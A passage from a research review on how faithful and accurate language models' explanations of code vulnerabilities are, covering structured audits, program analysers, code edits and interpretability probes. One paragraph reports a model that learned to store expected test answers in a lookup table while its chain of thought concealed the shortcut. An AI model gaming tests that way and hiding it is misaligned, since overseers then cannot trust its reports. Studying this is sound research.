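A model could understand a function perfectly and still fail some of these checks through mistakes that would not mislead a developer. It fails check 1 if it omits a pointer that plays no part in the fault, and check 3 if it uses a path label that it did not declare.

The consistency results are the most suspicious. Every model failed check 8 in at least half of its records, yet in Jin and Chen's study of code review, only about 2% to 6% of the free-text explanations contradicted their verdicts. Their study used much simpler code and a less exacting test, but a difference this large suggests that the form creates some of the contradictions. For instance, a model may identify a use-after-free but leave a required step out of its trace.

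*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models lose information when filling in a form. A coding agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash explained 20 bugs, five times each, in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. People judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. A language model then translated each explanation into formal statements, such as "this variable has no value on line 375" and "its value reaches line 2538", and a logic program checked whether the statements together implied the bug.

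It could confirm only 18 of the 88 valid explanations, usually because the translation left out facts that the prose contained. When Sistla and colleagues repeated the translation five times and combined the results, the number rose to 36. A check that treated every missing fact as an error in reasoning would have rejected most of the valid explanations.

Hu and colleagues used newer models, which write the record themselves, so the losses there may be smaller. Some of their results still suggest that the effort of filling in the form may contribute to gaps. Functions whose traces had gaps contained 1.66 times as many loops and 1.52 times as many NULL checks as functions without reasoning errors. Such functions also give the model more to write down. Nemotron had the fewest gaps, in 11% of its readable records. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can look better by writing less, since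 the auditor then has less to check.

Having to use a form can also worsen a model's reasoning. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic. When the prompt asked for a structured format, all six open models lost accuracy on average, by about 1 to 7 points, while three of the four closed models did not. Nemotron 3 Nano, which Hu and colleagues also used, lost about 5 points.

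The loss can be much larger with a long form. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 89% to 53% when it had to fill in a detailed form, largely because it ran out of room for its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. Haiku regained most of the lost accuracy when it could reason freely first and fill in the form afterwards.

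However, limited ability cannot explain all the errors that Hu and colleagues found. They report that Sonnet-5 writes the most structurally complete records, yet it failed the scope check in 59% of cases, compared with 47% to 51% for the other five models. These failures seem more likely to come from a mismatch between what the auditor requires and what a model treats as relevant.

Another study found far fewer false statements about code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked DeepSeek's chat model to predict the output of short Python programs step by step, then compared 1,257 of its claims with the programs. None of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. Of the 920 claims about what happened during a run, such as the value of a variable, about 10 were wrong. The programs were easy, and the model predicted at least 98% of the outputs correctly.

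Liu and Gao then had the same model audit 30 much harder pairs of functions, from PrimeVul. From reading the answers, they report that the model's statements about individual lines were almost always correct, and that it went wrong by overlooking things or misjudging their importance. They give no counts for this, but it contrasts with Hu and colleagues' records, 39% of which contain wrong state changes. Two people could compare a sample of the flagged records with the models' free-text explanations to see how many of the errors also appear there.

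Giving the model facts about the code as a checklist also changed its verdicts in the experiment. It called more functions safe, so the number of pairs it judged correctly fell from 10 to 5 or 6.

### What the 87% and the 60% measure

Hu and colleagues report that a model grader reading free-form explanations missed 87% of the reasoning errors the auditor found. This comparison has three problems.

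The auditor read the structured record, while the grader read a separate free-form answer from the same model. In one example, Sonnet-5's record sets a pointer to NULL and uses it in the next step, but reports no NULL pointer fault. The grader found nothing wrong with Sonnet-5's analysis. Hu and colleagues write that the grader rated the same record, but according to their description of the experiment, it read only prose, so it could not have caught an error that exists only in the record.

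The 87% also does not fit the published rates of agreement. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, both methods found errors in 32% of cases, and they disagreed in 61%. Even if every disagreement were an error that only the auditor found, the grader would have missed 61 of every 93 errors, or 66%. The same calculation gives at most 78% for DeepSeek-V3 and 59% for Mistral. Hu and colleagues may have counted failed checks instead of records, which would give a figure closer to 90%.

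Finally, the 87% is calculated as if everything the auditor flags were a real error. The auditor had low false alarm rates in the tests with planted errors, but Hu and colleagues excluded any errors it had already flagged in the original records, so those rates do not show how often it is right about an unaltered record. To find out, people would have to check a sample of its findings.

The grader does seem unreliable, though, because its results depended more on its instructions than on the explanations. It first found gaps in about 10% of the explanations, but found them in 76% to 97% of the same explanations when Hu and colleagues told it to look for each of the eight kinds of error.

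The abstract's other figure, that about 60% of correct verdicts came with "fabricated or unverifiable claims", comes from the manual audit. The closest figure in the audit's table is 61%, but that seems to be Sonnet-5's rate of wrong claims based on outside knowledge, such as the CVE number it cited for a Linux function. That would cover only one model and one kind of claim, and it would not be a share of correct verdicts. The 60% therefore should not be compared with the 30.3% from Lu and colleagues or with a lucky hit rate.

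A model can identify the right root cause and still make an error in a step of its explanation, so such an error doesn't show that a correct answer was lucky. In Hu and colleagues' study, 64% of the records for correct verdicts failed the consistency check, while Lu and colleagues found that 70% of correct verdicts had an acceptable root cause. If both rates applied to the same answers, at least 34% would have the right cause and a flawed record. The two studies used different models and code, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that their results are compatible.

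Studies that examine only wrong answers cannot find cases where a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) classifies mistakes in predicting what a program does, but it looked only at traces that ended in a wrong result. Liu and Gao checked all the traces, and several of the errors they found were in traces that led to the correct output.

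### Letting a program analyser decide

Even if every step of a record is correct, the record may leave out the input that triggers a fault. This matters most for "safe" verdicts, because showing that code is safe requires ruling out every execution that goes wrong, while a single one is enough to show that it is vulnerable.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a system, Evident, that does not let the language model give the verdict. Evident deals with warnings from static analysers, which are programs that look for faults in code without running it. Many of these warnings are false, and developers would like a language model to remove the false ones.

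A bug in an Android sound driver illustrates the danger. The driver rejects any input value above 16, copies the value into a variable n, and then writes to an array of 16 entries in a loop that runs up to n − 1. The check does not keep the loop within the array, although it appears to, because the input is a 64-bit number that may be negative and n has only 32 bits. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check and becomes 17 when the driver copies it into n, so the loop writes past the end of the array. Human reviewers and an earlier filter based on a language model had both missed this bug.

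In Evident, the language model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the objects the driver needs and calls the relevant code. The program analyser Frama-C/Eva then examines the harness, calculating with whole ranges of values instead of trying individual inputs. Its ranges may be too wide but never too narrow, so if Eva finds that the error cannot occur, no execution of the harness can cause it.

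A bug can still go undetected if the model writes the wrong harness. If the harness assumed that the sound driver's input was between 0 and 16, Eva would correctly report that the harness is safe, although the driver is not. According to the survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), the quality of verification in general depends on the harness, and harnesses written by language models often don't compile or don't reach the intended code.

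Li, Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring numerical inputs to cover the full range of their type. For every harness, they also check that no code narrows an input before the driver receives it, that Eva reaches the operation in the warning, and that the input's route to that operation skips no steps. If a harness fails a check, the model can try to repair it. If the repairs fail too, the warning stays.

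They tested Evident on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. These are the results with GPT-5.5. In the other three systems, the language model makes the decision.

| System | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs removed, of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid removing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
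| Evident | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |

Evident has the lowest accuracy, but it is the only system that kept all 40 real bugs. It also kept all 40 with three other models, while removing 78 to 98 false alarms.

The restrictions on the harness account for much of this. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and nobody checked the harness, the system removed nine real bugs. Requiring full ranges reduced that to one, and adding the checks reduced it to zero. In another variant, GPT-5.5 received Eva's results and made the final decision itself. It removed four real bugs, three because it was wrong about how C handles integers.

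A "no bug" result from Eva shows that the reported error cannot occur in the harness. It does not prove that the harness includes every relevant behaviour of the original driver, and Li, Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their three checks establish this. Keeping all 40 bugs is good evidence, but a system that loses 7% of real bugs would still keep all 40 about 5% of the time. Results on new code could also be worse, because the team developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, although with harnesses from a different model, and 39 of the 40 bugs came from one static analyser.

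The proof also does not show that the model could have explained why the code is safe. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini, working within BugLens, recognised that it had to compare a loop's limit with an array's size. It never looked up the two numbers, both 18, and kept the false alarm. Within Evident, the same model wrote a harness that included their definitions, and Eva made the comparison.

A failed proof also does not mean that the code is vulnerable. Of the 97 warnings that Eva analysed but could not rule out with GPT-5.5's harnesses, 57 were false alarms. In 22 of those false alarms, the code had the relevant safety checks, but Eva's ranges were too wide to show that the checks worked.

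## Testing explanations by changing the code

A program analyser can prove that an error cannot occur, but it can't show why a model gave its verdict. To investigate that, researchers change the code and ask the model again. If the model bases its verdict on the cause stated in its explanation, removing that cause should change both the verdict and the explanation. An edit that leaves the cause in place should leave both the same.

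Claude blamed sprintf for the vulnerability in get_conn_text, but the true fault was in the strncpy line. A researcher could test Claude's explanation by replacing only sprintf with a function that limits how much it writes. If Claude then called the code safe, its explanation was probably faithful, although wrong about the code. If Claude still called the code vulnerable, the sprintf call was not essential to its verdict. The developers' fix, which changes the strncpy line, would instead show whether the verdict depends on the true fault.

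Most researchers test explanations with the developers' fix because it already exists. But the fix removes the stated cause only if the explanation names the true one, so it can't show whether an explanation is faithful when the model reaches the right verdict but names the wrong cause. Researchers can instead ask the model which change to the input would reverse its verdict. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes this method for classification tasks in general. The researcher gives the model the changed input in a new conversation, so that its earlier answer can't influence the new one.

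| Edit | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the stated cause | The verdict changes | The verdict depended on something in the edit, possibly the stated cause |
| Removes the stated cause | Same verdict, same explanation | The model overlooked the edit, or would say the same about any similar code |
| Removes the stated cause | Same verdict, new explanation | The stated cause was not essential, or the code has a second fault |
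| Leaves the cause in place | The verdict changes | The verdict depends partly on something that the explanation left out |
| Leaves the cause in place | Same verdict, new explanation | The explanation depends on how the code looks |
| Leaves the cause in place | Neither changes | The answer does not depend on the feature that the researcher edited |

None of these results proves that an explanation is faithful. A fix usually adds code, so the verdict may change because of the extra length. A model that remembers a published vulnerability and its fix could also pass, whatever reason it gave. Models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a change after an edit means little unless the answers to the unedited code are stable.

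### Removing the documented fault

Lu and colleagues use a paired score that requires the right reason for both versions of the code, and even the best models scored below 30%. They draw a strong conclusion from this, writing that when a model correctly identifies a vulnerability, more than 70% of the time it fails to understand why the patch resolves it.

The figure appears to be a share of all pairs, including those in which the model never found the vulnerability, so it doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose a model explains the vulnerability in 40 of 100 functions and also handles the patched version in 28 of those 40 pairs. Its score is 28%, but it failed on the patched version in only 12 of the 40 pairs, or 30%.

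A failure on the corrected version can also take several forms. The model may report the old fault again, report a different one, or call the code safe for a bad reason. Under the grading instructions in *From SFT to RL*, an answer about corrected code is "incorrect" if it reports the same root cause as before and "unknown" if it reports another. Repeating the old cause suggests that the model overlooked the fix, while keeping the verdict but giving a new cause suggests that the old one was not essential to the verdict.

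Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) published figures in *VulInstruct* that allow a more direct test. They used the pairs from PrimeVul and CORRECT's scoring rules, with GPT-5 as the grader. A pair counts as right if the model identifies the documented vulnerability in the vulnerable version but does not report it in the corrected one. The middle column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

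| Model | Fault reported in vulnerable version | Fault reported in corrected version | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | about 7% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | about 16% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | about 29% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12% | about 12% | 3.9% |

If a model's explanations depended on the fault, it should almost never report the fault after the fix. The fix cut such reports by more than half for GPT-OSS-120B but made hardly any difference for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude named the true cause more often than the other three models, but in nine of ten cases it did not also get the corrected version right. Its correct explanations therefore can't have depended much on the fault itself.

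DeepSeek-R1 looks much better on the measure that Lu and colleagues had in mind. It got the corrected version right for 79% of the vulnerabilities it identified, and its results on the CORRECT dataset imply about the same share. This doesn't show that it understood the fixes, because it reported the documented fault in only 16% of all corrected functions. If its answers to the two versions had been unrelated, the share would have been about 84%.

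These calculations are approximate, and the paper's pair scores contain at least one error. With added security rules drawn from past fixes, Claude Sonnet 4 got 6.9% of pairs right but has a net pair score of 7.3 points, which would require a negative number of reversed pairs. DeepSeek-R1 did best with the added rules, getting 22.8% of pairs right.

*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison with the reference cause. For each of 1,000 vulnerabilities, its reference lists the key statements in the code and the conditions that trigger the fault. In one example, a function calls a helper to allocate memory, the helper returns a null pointer if the requested size is zero, and the function then uses that pointer. The same function uses a second pointer that could be null. A report about the second pointer would name the right function and category, but the fix for the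 documented fault would not affect that pointer.

The grader, GPT-5.5, is supposed to accept a report only if it cites every key statement and meets every condition. This may be too strict, because the program in the example can crash on either of two lines and both are key statements. A report that correctly traced one of the crashes would fail if the grader applied the rule literally. On reports written by GPT-5.5 itself, the grader agreed with people 78% of the time, while accepting every report would have agreed with them 58% of the time. Since each pair needs a judgement on both versions, grading errors could affect many pairs.

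### Edits that leave the fault in place

Lu and colleagues also tested whether models that explain a fault correctly still do so after edits that don't affect it. They chose 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, 20 for each of five CWE categories, because automatic edits to real projects could accidentally change the vulnerability.

The researchers first removed hints, including Juliet's comments and any revealing function names or printed messages. They then applied 26 kinds of meaning-preserving change, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs, to make the programs look as different as possible. Two of them marked the lines containing the root cause, which the edits left unchanged. Each edited program had to compile, and two people checked that its meaning was the same. Five programs failed at first and needed revision.

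These are the reasoning F1 scores for six of the ten models, and the average for all ten:

| Model | Plain prompt: original | Plain prompt: edited | Category named: original | Category named: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89% | 72% | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 58% | 87% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 23% | 96% | 80% |
| Grok-4 | 69% | 24% | 93% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52% | 12% | 69% | 44% |
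| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 24% | 51% | 58% |
| Average of ten models | 53.5% | 26.8% | 62.0% | 47.5% |

The edits lowered the models' scores by an average of 26.7 percentage points with the plain prompt and 14.5 points when the prompt named the category. The paper writes these figures as percentages, but in relative terms the scores fell by half and by 23%.

Inserted code makes a program harder for people to follow too, so Lu and colleagues go too far when they write that any such fall directly indicates over-reliance on features unrelated to the vulnerability. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro also suggest another explanation. It correctly explained 73% of the faults in the edited programs when it knew the category, but only 23% when it didn't. So the edits had not hidden most of the faults from it. They may have given it more code to criticize, and criticizing anything other than the actual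 fault counts as a wrong reason.

Claude Sonnet 4's score rose after the edits when it was given the category. Lu and colleagues noticed that it recognised the edits and suggest that its training may have prepared it for them. However, its precision fell from 51% to 46% while its recall rose from 52% to 79%. These figures are consistent with 51 counted alarms on the original programs and 90 on the edited ones, so Claude also flagged more code.

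The comparison has two smaller weaknesses. The published recall figures are consistent with 50 vulnerable programs in the original set and 52 in the edited set, so the sets don't match exactly, but two extra programs can't explain such large falls in recall. It is also unclear whether the original programs still had their hints. If they did, losing the hints caused part of the fall.

For faithfulness, the results for each program matter more than the averages. The most informative cases would be those where the model kept its verdict of "vulnerable" but changed its explanation from the true cause to a false one. The model would then have reached the same verdict without its original reason. An average F1 can't distinguish these cases from those where the model missed the fault.

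### Predicting what a program prints

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested nine models on predicting the output of a Python program, a task with more possible answers. The 479 programs came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Most of the models had up to five tries and were told after each wrong prediction that it was wrong.

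Experts read all the explanations that led to a correct output, without knowing which model wrote each one. Each explanation received three labels, and the experts then resolved any disagreements. A sound explanation had to correctly describe how the program gets from its input to its output.

| Model | Correct predictions | Share of these with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 55.1% |
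| Mistral | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| GraniteCode | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, 0.2% is one program each. GPT-5.2 had a lucky hit rate of 26% to 32% in Sun and Meng's vulnerability tests, so a model that is almost never right for the wrong reasons on one task can be so much more often on another. This is probably partly because a "vulnerable" verdict on paired code is right half the time by chance, whereas the output of a long program is hard to guess. The newest models may also have seen LiveCodeBench's problems in training, since it came out in 2024.

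Flawed reasoning on this task is also evidence about faithfulness. If the steps a model wrote down would have led to a different output, the model must have reached its correct answer some other way. This doesn't apply to every flawed explanation, since some errors don't change the result.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska then applied five kinds of edit: renaming variables, reversing the two sides of a comparison, swapping the branches of a condition, turning "for" loops into "while" loops, and unrolling loops. To unroll a loop, they moved its last one or two rounds out of the loop and wrote them as separate code after it. They report large falls, even for the best models:

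| Model | Original | Renaming | Reversed comparison | Swapped branches | "For" to "while" | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 81.0% | 78.3% | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 55.3% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 76.6% | 58.5% | 50.7% | 49.1% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 46.8% | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

These drops in score may not be real. After unrolling, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original scores, although they differ widely in ability. The simplest explanation is that only about 30% of the programs contain a loop that the method can unroll, and the rest counted as failures. The same problem would affect the other edits that need a particular loop, comparison or condition.

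Renaming should work on nearly every program, and it raised the scores of eight of the nine models. That increase may be an artefact too. Each program had up to two edited versions, so if one correct answer was enough, the models had up to two chances. Gemini 3's fall to 68.1% after renaming is harder to dismiss as an artefact. Scoring only the programs that each edit changed would settle the question.

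Individual cases still show that names can matter. SemCoder correctly predicted the output of a short function and gave a sound explanation. When Orvalho and Kwiatkowska renamed the variable arr to eAJMfVcq, both its prediction and reasoning were wrong.

*When Names Disappear* (2025) suggests that the names in a program can help a model recall an answer instead of working it out. In one test, the researchers gave programs new inputs and counted how often a model still predicted the original dataset's recorded output for the old input. After they obscured the names, such predictions became much rarer and often disappeared. A model that recalls an output this way can still write a step-by-step calculation that didn't produce its answer.

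### Running the model's own repair

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen have the reviewing model edit the code. When a model rejects a solution under the full prompt, a filter runs both the original solution and the model's repair on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

| Original solution | Proposed repair | Decision of the filter |
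|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the original |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails the extra tests | Fails the extra tests | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the model again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

Averaged over the five models, the filter removed more than half of the false rejections and let through slightly more buggy code:

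| Benchmark | Correct solutions rejected, before | After | Buggy solutions accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the filter uses the benchmark's own tests. Correct solutions should pass these tests, so running the tests without any model should produce almost no false rejections. Many of the remaining false rejections probably come from mistakes in GPT-4o's extra tests. Jin and Chen set out to study reviews without available tests, where the filter would have to rely on the extra tests alone.

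The filter also can't explain some of the changes. It can only turn rejections into acceptances, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted fewer buggy HumanEval solutions after filtering (6.4% instead of 7.8%). The two figures presumably come from separate runs.

The filter never compares the explanation with the repair. If the original fails a test and the repair passes it, the fault is real and the repair removes it, as far as the tests can show. But a model that knows what a function should do can write a new one without finding the mistake in the old one. In the memcached case, Claude might have rewritten both the sprintf and the strncpy call, which would have made the code safe even though the explanation still blamed sprintf.

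A triggering input, one that makes the program crash or return a wrong result, has the same limitation. It proves that a fault exists, but the explanation may describe a different fault. Conversely, the explanation in Jin and Chen's digit-counting example failed the label check, but a repair that followed its advice would pass the tests. That would be better evidence that the model had found the bug than a label is.

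A researcher could test an explanation by changing only the code it blames. For example, if the explanation blames a call to sprintf, the researcher could replace that call and run the program again on the triggering input. If the program still crashes, the explanation is wrong. This tests whether the explanation is true of the code. To test whether it was faithful to the model's reasoning, the researcher could ask the model for a new verdict on the changed program.

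### Reasoning that does not match the code a model writes

When a model writes code, the final program shows part of what the model did, so researchers can compare it with the model's reasoning. *BEAVER* (2025) did this for security. Its method calculates bounds on the probability that a model's final answer follows a security rule, given the preceding reasoning. The experiment used 10 prompts and 50 chains of thought per prompt from each of two open models. Some chains contained a draft that followed the rule. The method still certified the final answer as risky for 22% of these chains from one model and 49% from the other, a problem that a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

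*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a model's reasoning concealed a shortcut. Gemma3-4B, a small open model, received rewards for passing tests it could see. It often learned to store the expected answers in a lookup table instead of solving the problem, and these programs then failed hidden tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the chain of thought often contained only generic remarks about debugging. Other training methods made the explanations more faithful, in that the model mentioned the lookup table more often, but they did not necessarily stop it from using one.

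The two experiments show that a model's chain of thought can differ from what the model does in programming tasks. They did not ask a model to judge code, so they do not show how often this happens when a model gives a verdict.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also investigate which parts of the input influenced its verdict. Hannan (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in a Colorado State University master's thesis, *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection*. Each prompt contained the function under review and, as examples, several similar functions with their correct labels.

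Hannan used integrated gradients, a method that starts from a blank input, moves towards the real one in small steps, and adds up how strongly each token affects the answer along the way. Although the thesis often calls the resulting scores attention, they are different from the model's attention weights, which control how much information passes from one token to another. Hannan checked whether the 50 highest-scoring tokens included those that the developers later changed or, in one dataset, those where untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation.

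Among vulnerable functions that the model correctly flagged, fewer than 2% of the top 50 tokens were such tokens, while 44% to 53% belonged to the examples. Hannan concludes that the examples absorb most of the model's attention and that its verdicts do not reliably rest on the vulnerable code. The token counts in the thesis allow a comparison with chance:

| Dataset | Vulnerable tokens: share of prompt | Share of top 50 | Example tokens: share of prompt | Share of top 50 |
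|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyVul, Python | 1.0% | 0.9% | 77% | 48% |
| SVEN, Python | 1.0% | 0.5% | 75% | 48% |
| PyVul, JavaScript and TypeScript | 1.4% | 0.6% | 82% | 53% |
| NodeMedic, JavaScript | 2.3% | 1.2% | 71% | 44% |

The examples make up about three quarters of the prompt but only about half of the top 50 tokens, so they score lower than their length would predict. The vulnerable tokens make up so little of the prompt that a random choice of 50 tokens would include only about one, so the 2% figure is less damning than it sounds. Hannan's main finding still stands, because the model did no better than a random choice.

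A low score for the changed tokens is also weak evidence that the model ignored the fault. Many vulnerabilities consist of a missing check, which has no tokens in the old version of the function. Hannan mentions this problem and cites earlier work in which integrated gradients often failed to identify the code that mattered to a model.

A high score would not show sound reasoning either. Claude praised the strncpy call in get_conn_text, so it had evidently read the call and might have done well on a token-level test of whether it looked at the right place. Hannan's model also gave only a yes or no, so the thesis tests what influenced the verdict but not whether a stated reason was faithful.

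Switching off parts of a model gives more direct evidence about causes. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) did this using code that a model had originally classified correctly. Without one of its layers, the model detected 94% fewer vulnerabilities. Without another, it recognised only 19% of vulnerable samples but still 97% of safe ones. The paper takes this as a sign that vulnerability features are more specific than a general assumption of safety. But a damaged model that answered "safe" to almost everything would produce the same result. The experiment also provides no evidence about whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones.

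Directly changing a model's attention, called steering, can alter the reasoning it writes. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) used a model to grade explanations of deliberately obscured code for signs of shortcuts, such as relying on what a name suggests. The grader found these signs in 10.7% of explanations without steering and 2.7% with it. With steering, the explanations also went through the program step by step more often. The grader assessed only how the explanations read, so the model's actual use of names could have changed less.

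Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of vulnerability explanations in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They call a reasoning step faithful only if the model's internal activations contain the step's content and that content helps cause the output. They studied 200 security analyses by DeepSeek-14B, a fairly small open model.

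First, they trained linear probes to predict from the model's activations whether its analysis contained a certain step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes worked well, but the model had just reread its own analysis, so the activations could simply reflect the text. A classifier given only the text did about as well. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the analysis matched how the model had reached its answer.

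Li, Ma and colleagues then suppressed the pattern of activity that the probe associated with identifying a vulnerability, and had the model analyse 59 cases again. The verdict changed in 15 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when random patterns were suppressed. Suppressing the probe's pattern also removed the identifying step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained one. Two runs without intervention had produced identical texts, so random variation between runs can't explain the changes.

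This is weak evidence that the stated step and the verdict share a cause inside the model. The difference between this pattern and random patterns in the number of verdicts changed was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The pattern also represents identifying a vulnerability in general, not any particular cause. If a model named sprintf as the cause when the fault was in strncpy, the test could show that identifying a vulnerability contributed to the verdict, but not that sprintf did.

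The same study found that a faithfulness test can't replace a check of whether the explanation is true, and that even this check can fail. Three OpenAI models were given the code and a reference answer and judged the analyses. For DeepSeek-14B's analyses, their label of correct, partly correct or incorrect matched the human label in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched in 53%. One analysis blamed a buffer overflow on null characters inside a text. All three models accepted this explanation, although this overflow can't happen because all the functions involved stop at the first null character.

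## Common errors in explanations, and whether prompts, context or training reduce them

The explanation that blamed a buffer overflow on null characters failed because DeepSeek-14B misunderstood how the functions that handle the text work. Lu and colleagues catalogued mistakes of this kind. They read the wrong explanations among the 400 answers they had checked by hand, with no fixed list of errors in advance, and sorted what they found into 12 types in four groups:

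| Group | Error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Wrong focus | The model examines code that has nothing to do with the vulnerability |
| Reading the code | Data flow | It loses track of where a value comes from or how the program changes it |
| | Control flow | It misjudges which lines can run, or when a loop ends |
| | Logic within a function | It misreads a local calculation or operation |
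| | Logic across functions | It misjudges what a called function or outside system does |
| Drawing conclusions | Incomplete evidence | It ignores a check or other code that refutes its claim |
| | False cause | It takes a superficial feature of the code for the root cause |
| | False premise | It assumes something wrong about the environment or the input |
| | Contradiction | Two of its statements conflict |
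| Generating text | Hallucination | It invents variables, calls or dependencies |
| | Over-inference | It builds an all but impossible attack from weak clues |
| | Redundancy | It adds boilerplate that does not bear on the argument |

GPT-5 then applied the list to all 2,846 answers that had failed the comparison with the reference cause. One answer could contain several errors. Mistakes in reading the code and in drawing conclusions were the most frequent for all ten models. Incomplete evidence occurred 109 times in DeepSeek-V3's 456 answers, and misread logic within a function occurred 66 times in Claude Sonnet 4's answers.

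Incomplete evidence explains why the Google model in Ullah and colleagues' tests reported a missing length check that the program did contain. The hardware benchmark has a clear case of misread logic within a function. A circuit should keep the last nine bits it received by shifting them one place at each clock tick. The faulty module copies eight of the nine bits back to where they were, so they never change. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved the module and wrote that the nine-bit window "holds the last nine inputs".

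One error can also lead to another. A model that misjudges whether a branch can run may base a false claim about the cause on that mistake, and the answer then counts under both types of error.

Invented code was comparatively rare, with 21 cases for Grok-4, partly because of how Lu and colleagues define the category. In Hu and colleagues' cache program, for example, the model falsely claimed that cache_remove frees an entry. Because cache_remove exists, Lu and colleagues' scheme would probably count this error as misread logic across functions. A low count of invented code therefore doesn't mean that a model's statements about the code are mostly true.

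### Input validation as the default answer

Sun and Meng often found "insufficient input validation" cited in wrong explanations. It is an easy complaint to make about almost any function, because most functions take input and few check all of it. The prompt may also encourage it. DREA's planning model had to support a "vulnerable" verdict with a path from attacker-controlled input to a dangerous operation or a violated security boundary, and claiming that the input is unchecked is the quickest way to complete such a path. Sun and Meng give no figure for how often the phrase occurred.

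The habit did not make the models good at finding real input validation faults. Seven of the 100 pairs are in category CWE-20 (improper input validation), and each of the three models judged only one or two of them correctly.

The models did as badly or worse on faulty access control, where the problem is usually a protection that the developers left out. A reader can follow an attacker's input through a program line by line, but no line shows that a permission check is missing. To notice the omission, the model has to work out what the function should contain, for example by looking at how neighbouring functions handle the same request.

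Lu and colleagues' figures for NULL pointers fit this account. With the plain prompt, 72.5% of the answers about these faults did not match the reference cause, the highest share among the five most common categories. Many of these faults are also missing checks. When the prompt named the category, and so told the model which missing check to look for, the share fell to 52%. It stayed at 55.8% for integer overflows and fell by only one percentage point for out-of-bounds writes. But the NULL pointer figures come from only ten vulnerabilities.

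### Writing the reason before the verdict

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what comes before it. If the verdict comes first, the explanation can't influence it. Mahmud tested how much this matters.

In the standard version of the hardware benchmark, the model returns its verdict, a confidence score and a short reason, in that order. In the alternative, the model gives the reason first and is prompted to trace the signals, operators and timing step by step. To separate the effects of these two changes, Mahmud tested all four combinations on three models and measured the percentage of the 228 modules that each model judged correctly.

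| Order and instruction | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first, short reason | 69.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 | 73.5 |
| Verdict first, then a trace | 67.1 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 72.2 |
| Short reason first | 77.6 | 81.6 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| Trace first | 86.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 86.7 |

Putting the reason before the verdict, with no other change, raised the score by about 8 points. Adding an instruction to trace the logic raised it by another 5 points when the trace came before the verdict. When the trace came after the verdict, the instruction roughly tripled the length of the answers but didn't improve the score.

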